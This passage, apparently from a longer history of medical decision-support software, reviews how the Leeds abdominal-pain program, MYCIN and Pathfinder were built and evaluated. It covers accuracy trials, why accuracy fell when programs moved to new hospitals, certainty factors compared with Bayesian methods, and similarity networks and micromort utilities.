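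Liu and colleagues list CAD-A separately from the Leeds program, so its scores are not a direct test of de Dombal's system. But the two programs were closely related, and the test was too large to dismiss easily. The review also gives figures for whether the patient had appendicitis. In 4,998 of Sutton's cases, the program and the doctors each recognised about 81% of the patients who had it. The program correctly excluded appendicitis in 87.5% of the others, and the doctors in 90.5%. The program was therefore only slightly worse than the doctors on the decision that matters most for surgery, and most of its deficit must have come from confusing other conditions with one another.

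Sutton measured the program's accuracy on its own, which does not fully support his conclusion about its usefulness. A program that is right less often than a doctor can still help if it makes different mistakes and the doctor can tell when to trust it. The benefit also depends on how accurate the doctor already is. Clinicians who are right 65% of the time could learn little from a program that is right 59% of the time, but the junior doctors in the English study were right only 45.6% of the time at the start.

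Sutton (1989) addressed this question more directly in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review published earlier the same year. He criticized the existing studies for poor design, bias, selective reporting and naive statistics, and added that the computer lacked common sense. Yet he accepted that patients had fared better where hospitals introduced these systems. He attributed much of the effect to structured data collection and some to the feedback clinicians received from audit, and recommended that future research focus on those rather than on the computer.

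### The defenders' evidence

The program's developers had never claimed that all of its benefit came from the calculation. Adams and colleagues had described such systems as "above all, stimuli to good clinical practice". De Dombal (1990), in *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain*, drew on studies of nearly 100,000 patients and argued that computer support brought substantial benefits, mostly by providing a constant stimulus. Sutton held a similar view of what had helped. He and the developers disagreed about whether the computer added anything that a form and regular audit could not supply more cheaply.

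*Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared three kinds of support for inexperienced doctors, using 12,506 patients at Whipps Cross Hospital in London and Airedale General Hospital in Yorkshire. The doctors had forms alone, forms with the computer's advice, or forms with a computer-based teaching package. The paper reported that each kind of support improved the doctors' diagnoses and decisions. Forms with the computer's advice did better than forms alone, but forms with the teaching package did at least as well as forms with advice.

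This supports using a computer but weakens the case for consulting one about each patient. If doctors who practise on a teaching program do as well as doctors who receive a probability for each patient, the advice may work mainly by training the doctor. A hospital could then provide the training in advance, and its doctors would not have to stop and type while a patient waited.

Liu and colleagues accepted only one randomised trial, by Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter (1992), which included 5,193 patients and compared unsupported doctors with three supported groups. Unsupported doctors recognised 28.4% of appendicitis cases at the first diagnosis, compared with 42.4% to 47.9% in the supported groups, where false alarms did not increase. The difference in recognition was not statistically significant. Unsupported doctors admitted 42.8% of patients to hospital and the supported groups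 admitted 34.2% to 38.5%, which was a significant difference.

The trial may be less independent of the 1986 study than it looks. Wellwood, a surgeon at Whipps Cross, and Spiegelhalter were both authors of that study. Whipps Cross had contributed 5,194 patients to it, one more than the trial included. The hospital had admitted 42.8% of its patients in the baseline period, exactly the rate that Liu and colleagues give for the unsupported doctors. The trial therefore almost certainly used the same Whipps Cross patients, with those from the baseline period as its control group. If so, the comparison with unsupported doctors was another before-and-after comparison, and only the differences between the three supported groups, which were small, could reflect random allocation.

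The trial also did not settle whether support prevents perforations. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* (2017) gives the perforation rate with the Leeds program as 0.47 times the rate without any aid (confidence interval 0.19 to 1.15) and 0.81 times the rate with forms alone (0.31 to 2.16). The second result is compatible with anything from a two-thirds reduction to a doubling, so it provides almost no evidence about what the computer adds to the form. The reviewers judged the studies of appendicitis tools to be at high or unclear risk of bias, partly because the staff knew which patients' doctors had help.

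### Why accuracy falls in a new hospital

Liu and colleagues collected the Leeds program's results for appendicitis alone. The table shows how many patients with appendicitis the program identified, and in how many of the others it correctly ruled the disease out.

| Year and place of the test | Evaluators | Appendicitis recognised | Appendicitis correctly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Leeds | Leeds team | 99% | 96% |
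| 1976, another centre | Leeds team | 91% | 99% |
| 1980, another centre | Leeds team | 81% | 78% |
| 1987, another centre | Others | 72% | 53% |
| 1992, Whipps Cross | Partners in the 1986 study | 63% | 95% |
| 1993, another centre | Others | 53% | 90% |

Some of these tests were small. The 1987 test had 77 patients, only 18 of whom had appendicitis. The overall decline is still clear, and decades later machine-learned sepsis alerts lost accuracy in a similar way when hospitals adopted them from elsewhere. Across all the abdominal-pain tools in the review, the diagnostic odds ratio was about 12% lower for each later year of publication. But the reviewers examined one factor at a time, and the later tests of the Leeds program were also the ones done elsewhere by other people, so the effects of time, place and evaluator are hard to separate.

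A program might do worse after a move for several reasons, the simplest being that diseases occur in different proportions. Hasman notes that referral policy affects these proportions, since a surgical ward receives patients whom other doctors have already selected, while an emergency department sees whoever comes in. In the 1971 trial, 28% of the patients had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain. At Whipps Cross the figures were about 6% and 68%. The invented patient from the account of the Leeds program, with two signs whose likelihood ratios were 4 and 3.5, had odds of 8 to 1 in favour of appendicitis over non-specific pain. At Whipps Cross the same signs would give odds of 6/68 × 14, or about 1.2 to 1, but a program that kept the Leeds frequencies would still calculate 8 to 1.

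That kind of error produces false alarms, but the problem at Whipps Cross was missed cases. Among 1,985 cases there, the program missed 37% of the appendicitis cases, while the doctors in Liu and colleagues' comparison missed 21%. It raised fewer false alarms than they did, 5% against 8%. (These doctors did so much better than the 28% to 48% reported for the trial's own groups that the two sets of figures must measure different things.) Outdated disease frequencies cannot have been the main problem there, unless the program's frequencies were too low for appendicitis.

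Missed cases are easier to explain if the findings had changed. Patients who go straight to an emergency department may arrive earlier in their illness, before the typical signs have developed. Doctors may also define or record the signs differently. Suppose that the invented patient does have pain on release of pressure, a sign present in 70% of appendicitis cases and 20% of cases of non-specific pain, but an inexperienced doctor fails to elicit it and records it as absent. The program then multiplies the odds of appendicitis by 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, when it should have multiplied them by 3.5. The odds come out at less than 1 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, so non-specific pain becomes the leading diagnosis even though the program's arithmetic is correct.

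Hasman reports that doctors in different places interpreted the program's terms differently. He warns that this could make the program dangerous, and says that clinicians elsewhere needed training before they could use it properly. The Leeds team had defined its terms with great care, but the definitions only worked if the doctors filling in the form had learned them.

The studies tested few of these explanations. Adams and colleagues thought their results fell short of the original ones because junior doctors had replaced registrars as users of the program. They could have tested this by having a registrar and a junior doctor examine the same patients and then running the program on both sets of findings, but they did not. Liu and colleagues wanted to examine whether seniority affected the accuracy of unaided doctors, but too many studies had not recorded seniority. They found no link between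 the proportion of patients with appendicitis and the accuracy of the tools. That proportion measures only one part of the case mix, because two hospitals can have the same proportion of appendicitis cases but see them at different stages.

In Sutton's results, CAD-A's accuracy varied by 11 points across the three Scottish hospitals, while the clinicians were equally accurate in all three. If some hospitals had simply had harder cases, the clinicians would probably have done worse there too. The amended program was more accurate, and its accuracy varied by only 6 points, so the original program's design was partly at fault.

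### Two districts out of seven

In 1987, encouraged by good reports from other areas, seven district health authorities in the North Western Region of England introduced computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain on a trial basis. After 12 months, only two still used it in routine care. For *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993), Clyma and Lancaster interviewed people involved in the trial to find out why, including each district's chief executive, the consultant responsible for the system and clerical staff. The main problems they identified were a lack of support from consultants, a negative attitude among junior doctors and too little clerical help.

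None of these concerns the accuracy of the program. Clyma and Lancaster list no junior doctors among the interviewees, so the account of the juniors' attitude may have come from their seniors and managers. But the juniors had practical reasons to be reluctant. According to Hasman, the desktop version took a clinician five minutes per case, too long for someone who saw 15 to 20 patients a day. Liu and colleagues found reports of waits of up to 20 minutes for a result.

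The hospitals in the 1986 study had much more support. Each had a project leader, usually a consultant surgeon, who wanted the experiment to succeed. Several also had a project assistant who could enter data at busy times, follow up patients and report the outcomes to the doctors, at an average cost of £3,000 a year, more than the cost of the computer. Even with that help, doctors used the computer themselves in fewer than half of the possible cases. Districts that installed the program without a committed consultant or an assistant lacked much of what had produced the published results, including the feedback to doctors.

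Use elsewhere was just as uneven. In the six studies that reported usage, emergency doctors used decision tools for abdominal pain in 10% to 77% of cases. *Decision tools in health care* (Liu, Wyatt and Altman, 2006) described the Leeds system as "scarcely used today" after decades of development and testing. Hasman thought doctors would use such programs widely only if hospitals built them into their existing patient record systems, so that nobody had to enter the findings twice.

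## Rules, scores and the return to probability, 1973–1988

While the Leeds program was spreading to other hospitals, many researchers who built diagnostic programs were giving up on probability. Heckerman and colleagues trace the change to the early 1970s. Critics accepted that simple-Bayes programs had diagnosed well, but pointed out that these programs covered only small areas of medicine. The Leeds program chose among seven categories, whereas a physician on a general ward may have to consider hundreds of diseases. The critics expected the errors from false independence assumptions to become unacceptable as programs grew. G. A. Gorry took this view in a 1973 paper, although he had worked on probabilistic programs for heart and kidney disease.

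Later research partly supported the critics. In 1978, D. G. Fryback showed that a simple-Bayes program became significantly less accurate as it used more findings, and he traced the decline to findings that were not independent. In the Leeds group's field, methods that allowed for interactions between findings had done no better than simple-Bayes, so the loss of accuracy probably depends on how many overlapping findings a program uses.

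The probabilities were also hard to collect. Even if every independence assumption holds, a table for 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, roughly the scope of the internal-medicine program QMR, has 2.4 million entries, and no hospital had the records to fill it.

### MYCIN's rules

The best-known alternative was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues at Stanford University began to develop in 1972. It diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of about 500 if–then rules, which the builders wanted specialists to be able to read and change one at a time. One rule suggested treating for the bacterium *Pseudomonas* if the patient had burns. To decide whether an organism was present, MYCIN searched for rules with conclusions about it, then for rules that could establish the conditions of those rules, and asked the doctor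 when it needed more information. The doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule behind a question.

Most rules had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the conditions should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their factors:

CF = CF₁ + CF₂ − CF₁ × CF₂

When the conclusion of one rule was the condition of another, it multiplied them.

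A specialist had to supply only one number per rule, called a certainty factor. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a chapter of the book on MYCIN that Buchanan and Shortliffe edited in 1984, explains that this number combined the strength of the evidence with the risk of leaving an organism untreated. *Pseudomonas*, for example, got extra weight in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The builders accepted that probability and utility should in theory be separate, but their specialists were unwilling or unable to provide the extra numbers this required.

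### The blinded test

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight meningitis experts from other institutions judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written each one or that one prescriber was a computer program.

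| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases accepted by most experts (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

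MYCIN came first, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The differences among the ten prescribers were significant overall (p < 0.01), probably in large part because the student and the resident scored so low. The test is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists, but weak evidence that it prescribed better. No prescriber scored above 65%, partly because the judges disagreed. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, four judges chose penicillin, as MYCIN had. The other four added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's prescription.

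The test measured the accuracy of MYCIN alone, since no doctor treated a patient with its advice. It is also poor evidence that certainty factors are a good way to combine findings. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, reports that Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten cases in 1979 with the factors rounded to coarser scales. When they rounded every factor to the nearest fifth, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but the recommended treatment never changed. Even when they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1 (and their negatives), treatment changed in just three cases. Rounding had little effect because MYCIN's chains of rules were short, a single rule often settled a conclusion, and one antibiotic can cover many organisms. The program's strong results must therefore have come mainly from the content of its rules.

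### Why doctors never used it

The team had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, also from the 1984 book, the builders expected doctors to reject it for mundane reasons. Most physicians were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. A doctor who did want advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. On busy days the shared computer was slow, and a consultation could have taken 30 minutes to an hour. Many junior doctors found even the five minutes needed for the desktop version of the Leeds program too long.

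The project had other difficulties. Two of its infectious-disease specialists were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in building new programs that fixed problems in MYCIN's design. They stopped developing MYCIN in late 1978. Within five years new antibiotics had made much of its advice obsolete, so a hospital using it would have needed someone to keep revising the rules.

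### A likelihood ratio in disguise

Certainty factors turned out to be a form of the theory they had replaced. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains a result he first published in the 1980s. If L is the likelihood ratio of a finding, the certainty factor can be read as:

CF = (L − 1) / L if L is at least 1

CF = L − 1 if L is less than 1

A finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 has a certainty factor (CF) of 0.8, and one with a ratio of 2 has a CF of 0.5. MYCIN combines them to get 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9. If the findings are independent, Bayes' theorem multiplies the ratios to get 10, which also corresponds to a CF of 0.9. The two methods always agree for independent supporting findings because 1 − CF equals 1/L, where L is the likelihood ratio, and MYCIN's formula multiplies the values of 1 − CF.

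MYCIN's builders had partly arrived at this by trial and error. In the original version, eight or nine supporting rules could raise the support for an organism to 0.999, and a single contrary rule with a factor of −0.8 then reduced it to 0.199, just below MYCIN's 0.2 cutoff for considering a conclusion. Around 1977 the team changed the formula because such results seemed unreasonable. The new formula gives 0.995, exactly as Bayes' theorem does (1,000 × 0.2 is a ratio of 200, and 199/200 is 0.995).

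On this reading, a certainty factor measures a change in belief, so the resulting probability depends on the prior probability. A factor of 0.9 multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the probability from 1% to 9%, or from 50% to 91%. MYCIN left out prior probabilities. Its builders argued that each organism has a low prior when many are possible, but they admitted that this was not true of yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 50%.

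Certainty factors also require stronger independence assumptions than the simple-Bayes model they were supposed to improve on. Both methods assume that findings are independent among patients with a given disease, but MYCIN's formula also assumes independence among patients without it. With more than two possible diseases, this extra assumption is almost always false. In an example adapted from Heckerman's work, three diseases are equally common, and each of ten findings occurs in 80% of patients with disease A, 60% with B and 20% with C. Patients without A have either B or C. If they show the first few findings, they probably have B, which makes the remaining findings more likely too, so the findings are not independent among these patients.

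If a patient has all ten findings, simple-Bayes gives A a probability of 95% and B 5%. A calculation that multiplies likelihood ratios for each disease separately gives A 99.8% and B 76%, which add up to far more than 100%. Scaling them to total 100% gives A 57% and B 43%. The difference matters little to a doctor who can prescribe one antibiotic for both diseases, but it matters to a pathologist who has to name one of them. MYCIN's builders discussed this limitation in response to *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), a critical analysis by Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital, and conceded that their method might have failed if MYCIN had needed to pick a single best diagnosis.

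### Rules that ignore where a belief came from

The builders of MYCIN valued rules because each one was a separate piece of knowledge. Logical rules can safely be treated this way. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, however we learned that they are parallel and whatever else we know. But the conclusion of an uncertain rule can depend on how we learned its premise and what else we know, as Heckerman and colleagues show with an example from abdominal medicine.

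Peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, is a common result of appendicitis, so a rule might state that peritonitis supports appendicitis with a factor of 0.7. If a patient has vaginal bleeding, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) becomes more likely, and so does peritonitis, which a rupture also causes. The rule then raises the probability of appendicitis, but that probability should fall because the ruptured pregnancy would account for the peritonitis. Unlike a Bayesian network, the rule cannot represent this explaining away, because it responds only to the level of belief in peritonitis.

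Adding a rule that an ectopic pregnancy counts against appendicitis would repair this case, but the rule would also apply to a patient with no sign of peritonitis, for whom there is nothing to explain away. Heckerman concludes from a similar example that the only accurate solution within the rule format is a separate rule for every combination of observations. Ten yes-or-no observations would need 1,024 rules, and changing any one of them would require thinking about the others.

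Rules like MYCIN's also run from finding to disease, and physicians find it harder to judge in that direction. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people in general are more comfortable reasoning from cause to effect.

The three invented diseases show why a rule in this direction is hard to get right. When B and C are equally common, a single finding occurs in 40% of patients without A, so its likelihood ratio for A is 2 and its certainty factor is 0.5. In a hospital where B is nine times as common as C, the finding occurs in 56% of patients without A, and the certainty factor falls to 0.3. The expert would have to revise the rule even though each disease still produces the finding in the same share of its patients.

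### The switch that the expert noticed

The Pathfinder team, which began building its program for lymph-node diseases in 1983, tried several of these alternatives before returning to probability. The first version used logical rules without a measure of uncertainty, and its irrelevant questions frustrated the team's expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani. The team then tried the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer had developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, a finding can support a group of diseases without dividing the support among them, and some belief can remain uncommitted. If a finding gives 0.6 support to a malignant disease, the other 0.4 need not support a benign one.

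Pathfinder used a much simpler version, in which a finding could support only single diseases and all remaining belief stayed uncommitted. The team first asked Nathwani how strongly each finding suggested each disease, and separately how often each disease produced the finding. He kept insisting that the second set of numbers was much more reliable, so the team discarded the first set and used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each disease given each finding on its own. It then combined these probabilities using MYCIN's formula for supporting evidence.

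The result had two serious faults. A finding that ruled out a disease gave it zero support, which left its existing score unchanged. The method also counted prior probabilities again with every finding. Suppose one disease has a prior of 20%, its only rival has 80%, and the pathologist reports three findings that are equally common in both. The probabilities should stay the same, but the formula gives the first disease 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49, and its rival 0.99. Scaled to total 100%, these scores make the first disease 33% probable. These faults belong to Pathfinder's version and do not refute the full theory, which allows a finding to support every disease except one.

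Nathwani was satisfied with this version. Then the team realised that the numbers he had given could serve as probabilities in a simple-Bayes model, and changed the program's method without telling him. After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" Because he did not know about the change, his reaction could not have come from a preference for one theory, but it was still one person's impression from a handful of cases. His earlier satisfaction also shows that an expert's approval is weak evidence of a program's quality when he has nothing to compare it with.

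### The comparison of 1988

Many researchers doubted that the choice of method mattered much in a large program, and the MYCIN experiment with rounded factors seemed to support them. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 1988) tested this with Pathfinder, which then covered 51 diseases. Heckerman compared simple-Bayes, the Dempster–Shafer version and an "odds–likelihood" method, which multiplies likelihood ratios for each disease separately and is closely related to certainty factors. All three used the same probabilities from Nathwani.

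Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no diagnosis appearing twice. A pathology resident examined the slides and listed their features. Nathwani saw only this list, so that he had the same information as the program, and gave his own probabilities for the diseases. He then saw the output of the three methods in random order, rated from 0 to 10 how well each matched his beliefs, and could revise his probabilities.

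Heckerman also measured how much harm each method's errors would cause. He compared each method's top diagnosis with the one that had the highest expected utility under Nathwani's revised probabilities, and expressed the difference in micromorts. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

| Method | Nathwani's rating (0 to 10) | Same diagnosis as the standard (24 cases) | Average added loss |
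|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 micromorts |
| Odds–likelihood | 7.33 | 17 | 831 micromorts |
| Dempster–Shafer version | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 micromorts |

The Dempster–Shafer version was clearly worse (p = 0.004 for the added loss). Choosing it over simple-Bayes was equivalent to accepting an extra risk of death of about 1 in 100. This shows that the choice of method can matter.

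The evidence for simple-Bayes over the odds–likelihood method is much weaker. The top diagnoses from the two methods led to the same loss, and only Nathwani's ratings differed. Heckerman calls that difference significant, but its p-value of 0.07 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Heckerman and colleagues later wrote that simple-Bayes had been more accurate than the certainty-factor model, a stronger claim than these figures support.

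The analysis also left out two of the 26 cases. Nathwani had found the lists of features confusing, and both simple-Bayes and the odds–likelihood method had given every disease a probability of zero. Removing them was reasonable for comparing probabilities, but a pathologist with such a case would have received no help from either method.

### Whether experts reason with probabilities

Some researchers had a deeper objection to probability. They argued that experts do not think that way, that a program should describe how a good doctor reasons, and that probability theory is not expressive enough to do so. Heckerman and colleagues replied that they knew of no psychological studies showing that certainty factors or Dempster–Shafer theory described experts better. They added that simple-Bayes had come closest to the expert's judgement in their own experiment.

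That reply only partly answers the objection. The experiment compared the final probabilities, and a doctor can reach similar conclusions in a very different way, such as by recognising a pattern. Nathwani had also supplied the program's probabilities in the form that suits Bayes' theorem, while the ratios for the odds–likelihood method had to be calculated from them. Heckerman himself suggested repeating the test with an expert willing to judge likelihood ratios directly, and warned against applying the results to other fields.

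The study measured agreement with one expert, Nathwani, not whether the diagnoses were right. Heckerman did this on purpose, because a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck. But if Nathwani was wrong about how often a disease produces a feature, his error would affect both the program and the standard for judging it, so the study could not reveal it. The researchers had a true diagnosis for each case, from further tests, the course of the illness or an expert's examination of the tissue, but used it only to give common diseases more weight in the averages. They could also have reported how often each method was right.

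When the philosopher Patrick Suppes asked MYCIN's builders whether they were modelling how physicians think or how physicians ought to think, they answered that they were doing neither. They wanted a program that made good decisions and that doctors could understand. They believed that doctors had rejected statistical programs largely because these could not explain their advice, and the physicians they later surveyed rated explanation as the most important requirement for such a system. This argument concerns whether doctors will accept advice, which Heckerman's comparison did not test. MYCIN could explain its advice and still never reached the wards, so explanation was clearly not enough to get a program used.

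The independence assumption also remained a concern. In five of the 24 cases, Nathwani preferred the odds–likelihood output to the simple-Bayes output. Heckerman thought that overlapping features had made simple-Bayes too confident in these cases, and that the odds–likelihood method had partly hidden the same error by evening out the probabilities. Shortliffe, who had helped to invent certainty factors, came to favour a solution within probability theory. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman argue that Bayesian networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors and are a promising way to build practical expert systems.

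## How Pathfinder was built and tested, 1983–1992

The simple-Bayes version of Pathfinder had impressed its expert, Bharat Nathwani, but it assumed that findings were independent once the disease was known, which the team knew to be false. In some diseases, a lymph node with abundant follicles (round clusters of immune cells) is much more likely than other nodes to have damaged sinuses, the channels that carry fluid through it. From 1986 the team worked on a version that could represent such links, and then measured how much the improvement was worth to a patient.

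Pathfinder was for general pathologists, who examine tissue from every part of the body. More than 60 diseases can affect a lymph node: 25 benign diseases, 9 forms of Hodgkin's disease, 18 other lymphomas and 10 metastatic diseases, which have spread from elsewhere. The program considered more than 130 findings, about 100 of them visible under a microscope. Heckerman and colleagues cite a review of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma in which specialists largely agreed with one another but often disagreed with general pathologists. For certain diseases, the specialists changed the original diagnosis in as many as 65% of cases, the highest rate in the review, which shows how much a general pathologist might gain from expert advice. Referring a case to a specialist takes time and money, and a surgeon whose patient is already under anaesthetic often cannot wait.

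### A consultation

Heckerman and colleagues describe one consultation. Pathfinder starts by listing the diseases with their prior probabilities, which reflect only that a lymph node was removed for examination. The pathologist reports that follicles fill more than 90% of the section, and the program recalculates the probability of every disease. It does so again when the pathologist adds that the follicles lie back to back and show prominent polarity, meaning that each has a distinct light side and dark side.

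The pathologist then asks what to look for next. The program calculates the value of information of each finding not yet reported, using Gorry and Barnett's shortcut of treating each one as if it were the last. It then subtracts an amount for the expense, delay and tedium of making the observation. The program displays the four highest-scoring findings, and in this case the first is monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell.

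If the pathologist asks why, Pathfinder shows a bar chart comparing the two leading candidates, the early phase of AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia (a benign overgrowth of follicles). The chart has one bar for each possible finding about monocytoid cells. If the cells are absent, hyperplasia becomes slightly more probable relative to AIDS. If they are present or prominent, it becomes much less probable, and if they have merged into sheets, the relative probability does not change. The chart also gives the cost of looking, which is negligible here. It is easy to read because it leaves out most of the calculation, including the other diseases and all the utilities.

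The pathologist reports that the cells are prominent, and only early AIDS remains on the list. Most consultations end with several diseases still possible. The pathologist stops when no further observation seems worth making.

For most findings, the program took less than a second to update the probabilities. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991) reports that some findings about lymphoid cells could take almost 20 minutes because so many of them depended on one another, which was too long for a pathologist to wait during an operation.

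### Defining the findings and estimating the probabilities

The experts had to agree on how to define the findings before anyone could supply probabilities. One specialist called Sternberg–Reed cells, the giant cells typical of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" if there were one to five in four square centimetres of tissue, while another allowed up to ten. Four specialists met to settle such differences, and Nathwani decided any they could not resolve. The Leeds team had done similar work on the signs of abdominal pain and found that doctors elsewhere still needed training in the definitions.

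All the probabilities came from Nathwani's judgement. Some were as small as one in a million, so counting cases would have taken far too long. In the Leeds experiment, a program had done significantly worse with clinicians' estimates than with counted frequencies. The Pathfinder team had no counted frequencies, so it could not tell how much accuracy it lost by relying on estimates.

In early tests, the program ruled out the correct disease in more than 10% of cases because Nathwani had given a probability of zero to a finding that was rare but possible. Bayes' theorem multiplies probabilities, so a disease that reaches zero stays at zero whatever the pathologist reports next. Nathwani went through the whole table again, paying closer attention to unlikely findings. He also switched from estimating every finding for one disease at a time to comparing one finding across all the diseases, which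 he found much easier.

### Similarity networks

Heckerman and Nathwani failed when they first tried to draw a Bayesian network for the whole field. Heckerman would ask whether seeing one feature changed the probability of another, given the disease. Nathwani sometimes replied, "I've never thought about these two features at the same time before." He used one feature to distinguish the diseases in one small group and the other to distinguish those in a different group, and he never confused the two groups.

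Heckerman therefore designed a method that required only comparisons an expert makes in practice. He illustrates it with five causes of a severe sore throat: viral pharyngitis, strep throat, mononucleosis, tonsillar cellulitis and peritonsillar abscess. The expert links pairs of diseases that are easily confused, and continues until the links connect all five. Four links are enough, although there are ten possible pairs.

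For each link, the expert draws a small network, assuming that the patient has one of those two diseases. The network contains only the findings that help to tell them apart, with arrows between findings that depend on each other. In the network for strep throat and viral pharyngitis, for example, pus on the tonsils depends on how many tonsils are affected. This network omits the patient's voice, which is equally likely to be muffled in both diseases. The network for tonsillar cellulitis and peritonsillar abscess includes it because it helps to distinguish those two. A program then combines the small networks into one for all five diseases, keeping every finding and arrow that appears in any of them.

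This works because a statement about a pair of diseases also applies to each disease separately. If two findings are independent whenever the patient has either strep throat or viral pharyngitis, they are independent in each disease. The links reach every disease, so the small networks together cover the whole field. The method also cannot miss a useful finding. A finding that does not help with any linked pair must be equally probable in both diseases of each pair. Because the links connect all the diseases, the finding must be equally probable in all of them, so it cannot help with diagnosis.

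With this method, Nathwani built the lymph-node network in about 35 hours. He spent three of them linking the diseases and the rest on the small networks. In *Toward Normative Expert Systems Part II*, Heckerman and Nathwani credit both this method and a way of grouping diseases, described below, with making the program practical to build.

The proof that the combined network is valid requires, among other things, that no combination of findings can completely rule out a disease. Pathfinder did not meet this condition, because many of its probabilities were zero. Nathwani spent more than eight hours checking the full network by eye, which he called "quite painful". This was a weak safeguard, because he had been unable to draw the same large network directly.

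The team also used approximations. Six types of cell share the space in a lymph node, so a higher percentage of one leaves less room for the others. An exact network would connect all six to each other, but Pathfinder treated them as independent given the disease and then excluded combinations that could not add up to 100%.

The method also assumed that only one disease was present. This was reasonable for Pathfinder because two diseases in the same patient nearly always appear in different lymph nodes or in different parts of one node. *Similarity Networks for the Construction of Multiple-Faults Belief Networks* (2013) extends the method to problems in which several faults can occur together.

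### Fewer numbers from the expert

The extra arrows in Pathfinder's network raised the number of probabilities it needed to 74,854. Heckerman reduced the work with what he called partitions. For each finding, the expert sorts the diseases into groups within which the finding is equally probable, then supplies one set of probabilities per group. In the sore-throat example, spots on the palate are likely in strep throat and tonsillar cellulitis and unlikely in the other three diseases, so the expert supplies two sets of probabilities instead of five.

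| | Simple-Bayes version | Network version |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the model | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities supplied by the expert | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours to define diseases and findings | 8 | 8 |
| Hours to build the network | none | 35 |
| Hours to supply probabilities | 35 to 40 | 39 |

The network therefore required fewer numbers from Nathwani than the simpler model did. Partitions also made his numbers more consistent. He could rarely repeat an estimate to more than one significant figure, so if he judged a finding separately for two diseases, he might give two different probabilities even when he believed it was equally likely in both. The program would then treat the finding as evidence for one disease over the other. Partitions let him give one estimate for a whole group of diseases instead. Dead cells in the tissue, for example, mainly show how aggressive a disease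 is, so he could group the diseases by aggressiveness.

The builders estimated that the extra work took about 40 hours. This excludes the time spent inventing the method and writing its software, both of which later projects could reuse.

### Measuring the harm of a wrong diagnosis

Some mistakes in diagnosing lymph-node disease are much more serious than others, but some early versions of Pathfinder didn't account for this. They recommended whichever observation would reduce uncertainty the most. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) gives the example of a patient with Hodgkin's disease, who has a 90% chance of a cure with prompt treatment. If a pathologist mistakes the disease for a harmless infection, the chance may be below 20% by the time the patient comes back with major symptoms. Mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease, by contrast,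 leads only to a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics.

The team held that the utilities should be the patient's, but the program needed a single set, so they used Nathwani's because he knew the consequences of each mistake. His interests as a specialist could distort his answers. Specialists want to distinguish diseases that have the same treatment, because this helps research, and a wrong diagnosis can embarrass them or get them sued. To set these concerns aside, Nathwani imagined that he was the patient.

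He also needed a single scale for both minor and fatal outcomes. Money alone does not work, because if the price of a risk were always proportional to its size, someone who would accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would also accept certain death for $10 million. The decision analyst Ronald Howard had proposed a model in which the price is proportional only when the risk is small, typically below 1 in 1,000. Howard's unit was the micromort, a one-in-a-million risk of death, which Heckerman had also used in the 1988 comparison.

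Nathwani's answers about what he would pay to avoid various risks of death gave a typical rate of $20 per micromort, in 1988 dollars. The team asked how much he would pay to avoid each minor outcome and converted the answer to micromorts at that rate. For example, if he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, their disutility was 5 micromorts. For serious outcomes, he imagined a pill that would either cure him or kill him at once without pain. The outcome's disutility was the highest risk of death at which he would still take the pill.

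The $20 rate is uncertain. The team asked about risks between 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,000, most of which are too large for the proportional rule to apply. Nathwani's answers fitted that rule only to within a factor of two, and another person's might be very different.

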